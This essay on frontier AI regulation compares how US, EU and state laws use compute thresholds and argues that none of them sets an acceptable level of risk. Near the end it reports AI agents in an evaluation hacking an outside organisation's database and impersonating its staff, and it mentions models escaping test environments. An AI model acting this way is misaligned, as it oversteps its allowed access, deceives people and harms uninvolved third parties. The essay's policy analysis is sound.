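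The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has two features that California's lacks. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that gives details such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also adopt rules, including further reporting requirements. The office could demand more information about test results, but the act doesn't clearly authorise it to set a maximum level of risk.

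### Auditors in Illinois

A new Illinois law requires the audits that California dropped. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer's auditor must have experience with the safety of frontier models or with employing people who have that experience. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks and transparency. The developer must publish a summary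 and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

Because that section requires a developer to follow its own framework, the auditor can discover that the developer skipped a promised test or ignored its own limit. This is an improvement on California, where an outsider might learn of such a failure only from a whistleblower. But the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the limit was sensible or whether the model is safe. Similarly, a company that is losing money can pass a financial audit if its accounts are accurate.

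### The answers side by side

| Law | What the developer must do | Who sets the acceptable risk | Who checks | What would stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order (2023, revoked 2025) | Report red-team results and safety measures | Nobody | The government receives the reports | Nothing in the reporting section |
| EU AI Act | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | The act leaves this open | The Commission | A Commission request to restrict or withdraw the model |
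| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Set limits in advance, test against them, report to the AI Office | The provider | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the AI Office | A risk above the provider's own limit |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Take reasonable care, write a protocol, be able to shut the model down | The developer at first, then the courts | A yearly auditor and the attorney general | An "unreasonable risk" of critical harm |
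| SB 53, California | Publish and follow a framework, publish assessment results | The developer | The attorney general | The developer's own framework |
| RAISE Act, New York (from 2027) | The same, and file a disclosure statement | The developer | A state office and the attorney general | The developer's own framework, or a missing disclosure statement |
| SB 315, Illinois (filing from 2027, framework from 2028) | The same as in New York, and hire an auditor | The developer | A yearly auditor, a state agency and the attorney general | The developer's own framework, or a missing disclosure statement |

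### A model that helps a little

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which puts it above every threshold in the table. Before release, the company recruits 400 people with no training in biology. It gives them a harmless task that resembles one step in making a biological weapon, and lets half of them use the model. Of the 200 people without the model, 40 succeed, or 20%. Of the 200 with it, 64 succeed, or 32%. The gain is 12 percentage points, and the usual 95% range for it is

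0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80/200 + 0.32 × 0.68/200) ≈ 0.12 ± 0.085,

or about 3.5 to 20.5 points. The model almost certainly helps, but most people still fail with it.

If the US order were still in force, the company would have to report this result and describe any safeguards. This requirement would apply even without NIST's guidance, because biological weapons were among the order's interim subjects. The company could then release the model without violating the reporting rules, even if an official found the 12-point gain alarming.

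Under the EU code, the decision depends on the limit the company chose beforehand. If the limit was a gain of 10 points, the model fails, and the company has to add safeguards and assess the risk again. If the limit was 25 points, the model passes. If it was 15 points, the model passes if the company uses its best estimate of 12, but fails if the company leaves a safety margin by using the top of the range, 20.5. The company also has to judge how far success at one harmless task indicates an ability to make an actual weapon.

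A company that hadn't signed the code would have to persuade the Commission that it had adequately reduced the risk by other means. Whether or not the company had signed, the Commission could do its own evaluation of the model and ask for more safeguards if it found serious and substantiated concern. It is unclear from Article 93 whether 12 points would be enough. If the company broke its duties under the act, it could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $60 million.

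SB 1047 would have required the company to keep the details of the experiment, take reasonable care to add safeguards, and withhold the model if the remaining risk was unreasonable. The attorney general could have argued that even a small increase in the number of people able to make a biological weapon was an unreasonable risk, given how many could die. The company could have replied that most people still failed and that the information was publicly available, which mattered because the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill set no numerical limit on risk, so a judge or jury would have had to decide between these arguments.

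In California, the company must first determine whether its finding concerns a "catastrophic risk". For weapons, SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to dozens of casualties or a billion-dollar loss by providing "expert-level assistance". Help that raises novices' success rate from 20% to 32% may not meet that definition. If the company's framework covers the finding, the company must follow that framework and publish a summary of the assessment when it releases the model, though it can redact details that would endanger public safety. The finding isn't a critical safety incident, because the model hasn't harmed or deceived anyone.

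If the framework forbids release at gains above 10 points, releasing the model would be illegal and could bring a fine of up to $1 million, or 0.05% of the company's revenue. But the company could apparently raise its limit to 15 points, release the model, and publish the new framework with a justification up to 30 days after the change. Its statements in the meantime would still have to be truthful. The EU code is stricter because it is meant to stop providers from adjusting their limits just before a release.

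New York would require much the same as California, provided the company had filed its disclosure statement. The bill New York's legislature first passed would have required the company to defend the release itself as reasonable. In Illinois, an auditor would check whether the company had run the assessment its framework promised and respected its own limit. If that limit were 15 points, the auditor could report full compliance. The audit is annual, so it might take place months after people had started using the model.

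### Duties a developer can plainly fail

Some duties leave little to judgement, most clearly the deadlines for reporting incidents. In New York and Illinois, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred. California allows 15 days. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to CSIS, the EU code has four deadlines. A provider has two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a major cybersecurity breach, ten if someone has died, and 15 if the incident seriously harms people's health or rights, property or the environment.

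Officials can check whether a company has published a framework, filed a disclosure statement, hired an auditor or reported an incident on time, but a company could meet all these requirements with a very dangerous model. A developer may also dispute when it learned of an incident or whether the event counted as one. In New York and Illinois, operating without a disclosure statement costs $1,000 a day.

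Security duties address the danger more directly, because a thief who steals a model can remove its safeguards. The laws define these duties vaguely. Article 55 requires "adequate" protection, SB 1047 required "reasonable" protection, and SB 53 only requires developers to describe their practices. The EU code is more specific and lists measures such as multi-factor authentication and encryption of stored parameters, though a provider can substitute others that achieve the same purpose. An inspector could test many of these measures. They protect the model from outsiders, but a well-secured model could still help a paying customer plan an attack.

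An auditor could also have tested SB 1047's shutdown requirement by asking the company to demonstrate a shutdown. None of the later state laws includes the requirement. Being able to shut a model down is useful however dangerous the model is, because it limits the damage once someone notices a problem, but it doesn't show that the model was safe to release.

The duties that concern the model's own safety have no fixed pass mark. SB 1047 and New York's first bill would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk, but neither ban took effect. In the EU, a provider must reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can ask it to withdraw a model. Under the three state laws, a test result can block a release only if the developer's own framework provides for it.

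## Whether thresholds answer the demand for a standard or move it

An Illinois auditor can confirm that a developer kept to its own risk limit, but nobody in Illinois tells the developer where to set it. Gaps like this one support a general argument about compute thresholds:

1. To enforce safety, someone has to decide what counts as safe enough.
2. A compute threshold settles only which developers and models the law examines.
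3. The duties behind the threshold leave the acceptable level of risk to developers, evaluators, officials or courts.
4. So the threshold moves the demand for a safety standard to someone else, without meeting it.

The third premise has an exception. Under the reporting section of Biden's order, officials received test results but had no power to act on them, so nobody had to decide how much risk was acceptable. The order therefore postponed the demand for a standard, and "moved" better describes what the European and state laws did.

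The first premise is too broad, because governments enforce many safety measures without deciding how safe the whole product has to be. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) gives the example of seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the US government required seat belts in all new cars from 1968 without defining what made a car safe. By a federal estimate, seat belts have saved over 8,900 lives a year in the past four decades.

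An AI law could similarly require developers to disconnect test environments from the internet, and legislators would only need evidence that this helps. But a list of precautions can't settle whether a company may release a model that makes novices somewhat better at growing a pathogen, so the first premise holds for decisions like that.

### A filter that never claimed to be more

Defenders of thresholds can fairly reply that they never proposed thresholds as standards. Heim and Koessler intended them mainly to let regulators see the risks and to make companies invest in understanding them. Safeguards would depend on later tests. Transformer wrote in 2024 that it would be "foolish" to let compute alone decide whether a company may deploy a model.

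Treating compute thresholds as triggers for scrutiny answers the charge that their defenders confuse size with danger. But it leaves the argument intact, because the defenders already accept its second premise. They also have to explain what happens at the second stage.

In practice the second stage often begins with another trigger. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies, and every policy METR examined for its first edition in 2024 used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, describes these thresholds in the same terms that legislators use for compute, saying that they "trigger additional scrutiny and/or safeguards". A company whose model crosses a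 capability threshold knows that it has more work to do but still has to judge when it has done enough.

OpenAI's proposal for limits based partly on pre-training loss has the same structure. As Kaplan summarises it, a company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. A company can easily measure a model's loss, but the milestone would have to serve as a safety standard, and it is much harder to write than the loss limit.

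### Achiam, Shavit and a duty about cyberattacks

In June 2026, Joshua Achiam, a longtime safety researcher at OpenAI, blamed the AI safety community for fighting over compute thresholds instead of preparing standards that governments could use. Yo Shavit, who had worked on AI governance there, defended thresholds because they protect small models from rules meant for large ones.

The two positions are compatible. Shavit's point concerns whom the law spares, and Achiam's concerns what it asks of everyone else.

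Achiam's complaint is partly fair. Safety researchers had drafted standards, but few that an inspector could apply. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), for instance, proposes four minimum safeguards for companies whose AI agents do much of their AI research. One is that developers have robust tools for detecting agents that egregiously misuse the company's computing power. An inspector could test this by starting an unauthorised job and seeing whether anyone noticed. Another is that developers "thoroughly understand" the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems. An inspector couldn't check this without first deciding what a developer needs to know.

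It is less clear that the fight over thresholds caused the shortage. Russell described the same gap in 2019, when AI law had no compute thresholds, four years before Biden's order. The gap then was mostly in scientific knowledge, which lobbyists would not have supplied by ending their argument over the 10^26 threshold.

Shavit's defence rests on a point Transformer made two years earlier, that without a filter every startup would have to pay for dangerous-capability tests. That protection weakens if the threshold stays fixed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, and they won't all come from giant companies. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that a revenue threshold would protect startups better, because a small team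 can build a costly AI model. The firm has an interest because it invests in such startups, but its observation is correct. A company that has spent its investors' money on a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations and sold almost nothing is above the compute threshold and below any plausible revenue threshold.

Achiam's alternative was a duty covering models that could reasonably be expected to aid cyberattacks. This wording is a trigger because it selects which models the duty covers. It may be mistaken for a safety standard because lawyers would call such open wording a "standard". Any safety standard would have to come from the part of the rule that says what the developer of such a model must achieve.

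Suppose a regulator keeps a secret set of 50 hacking tasks. The trigger is ten tasks, so the law covers any model that solves at least that many with its safeguards switched off. The standard is one task, so the developer may release a covered model only if professional testers, working against its safeguards for 200 hours, get it to solve no more than one. Legislators could set the trigger roughly, since a mistake would lead to some needless testing or miss a model. But they would need to know how much real damage goes with each additional task to justify the standard, and nobody has measured that.

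California's legislators had already tried something close to Achiam's trigger. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says an early version of the bill targeted models with a "hazardous capability" and used an operation count to help identify them. The definition also covered models that developers expected to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Zvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* says legislators removed the capability clause when they added the $100 million cost condition.

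A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of that post asked how much help a model had to give before the bill's danger clause applied, and by what standards anyone should measure that help. The reader was already confident that some freely available models gave bad actors at least a little help. The same question would also apply to Achiam's rule. Almost any model that can write software gives an attacker some help, so a duty that set no minimum would cover thousands of small developers, the people Shavit wanted to protect.

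As a trigger, though, the cyber clause has an advantage over compute because it would cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that was exceptionally good at breaking into computers. California's definition of a frontier model excludes such a model. Developers could often predict this ability before training from the abilities of the previous model. A sensible law might use both triggers, but it would still need a standard for the models they covered. The compute threshold would spare most developers from having to ask whether their models had this ability, and the cyber clause would cover the models below the threshold that did.

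### Safety arguments without a pass mark

Regulators in some dangerous industries don't set a fixed pass mark. In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. After a public inquiry under the judge Lord Cullen, Britain required every offshore operator to write a safety case, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the operator has found the ways its platform could cause a major accident and has brought the risk low enough. An operator may not run the platform until the regulator accepts the safety case. The Seveso directive's safety reports for chemical plants are similar.

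"Low enough" here means as low as reasonably practicable. An operator has to take a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, a stricter test than Judge Hand's formula. If a £3 million fire wall would prevent an expected loss of £2 million, the operator could leave it out under Hand's formula but would probably have to build it under the British duty.

The British system does have some numbers. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplaces, has long treated a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 as generally intolerable for a worker, and one below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. These limits differ by a factor of a thousand, and between them the operator has to persuade an assessor.

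So regulators can enforce safety without a single pass mark, and this is the best reply to the first premise. But the demand for a standard has moved to the assessor, who still decides what is safe enough for each platform. This works tolerably well because the assessor can refuse the operator's argument and has evidence to check it against. Engineers understand how gas burns, and offshore operators have decades of records of leaks and failed valves.

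An assessor of AI models would have much less. In a safety case for a model that is good at hacking, the developer might argue that its safeguards stop most attackers, that monitoring catches the rest, and that defenders will use the model to repair flaws first. To check the first claim, the assessor needs to know whether the testers tried as hard as real attackers would. Bommasani and colleagues described methods for evaluating models in 2025 as "nascent and ad hoc", and found no common standards for measuring how much AI adds to what people can already do.

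The AI laws also don't give anyone the offshore regulator's power to withhold permission until the argument is good enough. Bommasani and colleagues mention safety cases mainly as something developers should disclose, so that outsiders can see how developers justify their decisions. Disclosure would let outsiders criticise a bad case, but it wouldn't let them stop the release.

Safety cases also fail when nobody reads them sceptically. In 2006 a British air force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had recently completed a safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found to be full of errors, with about 40% of the listed hazards still open. Those responsible had assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service was safe anyway, and treated the case as paperwork. A developer that has released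 ten models without a disaster could easily treat the safety case for its eleventh the same way.

### Evidence first, standards later

The third reply is that the standard is missing, but the duties a threshold triggers can help show what it should contain. Bommasani and colleagues make this case in a report written at Newsom's request after he vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 followed many of its recommendations. They start from what an international scientific report on AI safety calls an "evidence dilemma": rules written too early may be useless, but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. They therefore recommend policy that generates evidence.

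Under the proposal by Bommasani and colleagues, developers would disclose how they test their models and what they do about the risks. Outside researchers would check those claims, with legal protection against companies that might ban or sue them. Developers and users would report harmful events to a government office, which would look for patterns and pass on warnings. Bommasani and colleagues write that disclosure of safety practices helps show whether more rules are needed "to lower risk to acceptable levels", but they don't define an acceptable level. Their proposal leaves that to future legislators, who will presumably know more.

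Building codes are the most encouraging of the precedents cited. California limits steps to 7.5 inches high and requires them to be at least 10 inches deep, and the code as a whole reached its balance of safety and cost through "significant trial and error". Builders could learn that way because a bad staircase hurts one person at a time and can be compared with thousands of other staircases. Regulators might learn from ordinary AI incidents in the same way, but if a model helped start an epidemic, many people would be harmed before anyone could learn from the mistake.

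Bommasani and colleagues' account of tobacco suggests that evidence alone may not lead to strong regulation. Strong studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the packet. Cigarette companies had lobbied against stronger rules and paid for research meant to keep the link in doubt. Bommasani and colleagues accept that disclosure can become "transparency washing", in which companies publish a great deal and change nothing. They recommend a concrete plan for how officials will use the information companies disclose.

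### Signs that the evidence is leading to rules

If officials could trace a requirement to particular reports, and a developer could fail to meet it, that would be evidence that this approach is working. An increase in the number of reports would not show this.

The reports would also have to let the state compare how often incidents occur under different conditions. Suppose California receives 14 reports of a model escaping a test, 12 from environments with internet access and two from sealed ones. If developers ran 200 tests of each kind, the escape rates were 6% and 1%, and requiring sealed environments is a good rule. If they ran 2,000 tests with internet access and only 20 without, the rates were 0.6% and 10%, and sealing looks useless or worse, perhaps because developers sealed off only their most dangerous models. The 14 reports would be identical in both cases. An SB 53 incident report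 gives the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. It doesn't give the number of tests without an incident, so the state can't calculate these rates.

Someone would also have to confirm that the reports are complete. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but Illinois legislators evidently saw the same weakness, since they required audits. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that SB 53 aligns only partially or vaguely with the analysis's ten governance principles.

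Published frameworks are easier to track than incidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from established risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. If someone repeated the scoring each year and the scores of companies under SB 53 rose faster than those of companies outside it, that would be some evidence that the law had helped. Higher scores would show better procedures, but a company can follow a good procedure and still accept too much risk.

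California's response to the July 2026 escapes is the best case so far for the evidence-first view. Within four months, the escapes had led the state's advisers to recommend baseline standards. But the evidence came from the companies' public announcements, not from SB 53's reporting duty, which probably did not apply. The episode suggests that incidents can push governments towards a standard, but it is weak evidence that threshold laws bring those incidents to light.

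A smaller episode in October supports the same conclusion. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes how the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch AI's live website for answers, tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published accounts of the incident, though no regulator required them to. Epoch AI then proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. An outsider could check all three, but they govern how people test models and do not establish which models are safe to release.

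Another risk is that the evidence only confirms what companies already do. CSIS found that, up to June 2026, the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the strictest failed. A standard that mirrors industry practice would catch a careless company but not a mistake the whole industry shared.

### Who has to answer, and who pays for a mistake

Moving the demand for a standard to someone else serves a purpose, because the people asked to set one differ in what they know, when they act and what they lose by being wrong.

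| Who decides what is safe enough | When | What they know | Who pays if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Before release | More than anyone else | Mostly the public; the developer risks fines, lawsuits and lost customers |
| An outside evaluator | Before release, or once a year | What the developer shows them | Mostly the public; the evaluator risks its reputation |
| An official | Before or after release | Developers' reports and the government's own tests | Mostly the public; the official answers to politicians |
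| A court | Usually after the harm | Evidence that both sides have had to produce | The developer, if it loses and can pay |

Developers know the most and have the strongest reason to be lenient. Bommasani and colleagues use the oil industry to show what can follow. ExxonMobil's scientists predicted global warming with an accuracy of 63–83%, while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues stress that AI companies do not necessarily share the oil industry's motives, but still recommend checking AI companies' claims.

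Courts, by contrast, can force a company to hand over documents, but they usually act late. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of all computers on the internet within a day. There were no rules for network security, so the response fell to a criminal court, which sentenced Morris to probation, a fine and community service. The flaws that the program had exposed remained. In the tobacco litigation, companies agreed in 1998 to pay an estimated $200–240 billion over 25 years, about four decades after the studies that should have warned their customers.

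AI companies have begun to suggest who should meet the demand for a standard. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Such a body could act before release and compare models from several companies, which no single developer can do. It would also have to write down what a model must do to pass. Anthropic's June framework would instead have developers answer to a government agency "with the authority to act on the results".

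The consequences of a mistake affect how carefully anyone chooses the acceptable level. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after industry lobbying and gave up liability provisions. If a developer expects a month's delay to cost $50 million, the law's maximum fine of $1 million gives it no financial reason to wait, though the risk of lawsuits or of losing its customers' trust might.

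Neely points out that ships and electrical goods had private safety standards long before governments wrote any. Insurers funded Lloyd's Register, which graded ships' hulls, and in 1894 fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical devices. The insurers needed good standards because they paid when a ship sank or a building burned, and they had enough losses to learn from. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage insurance for AI. That could work for data breaches and faulty software, but it would work less well for a catastrophe that cost more than the developer and its insurers could pay, since everyone else would bear the rest.
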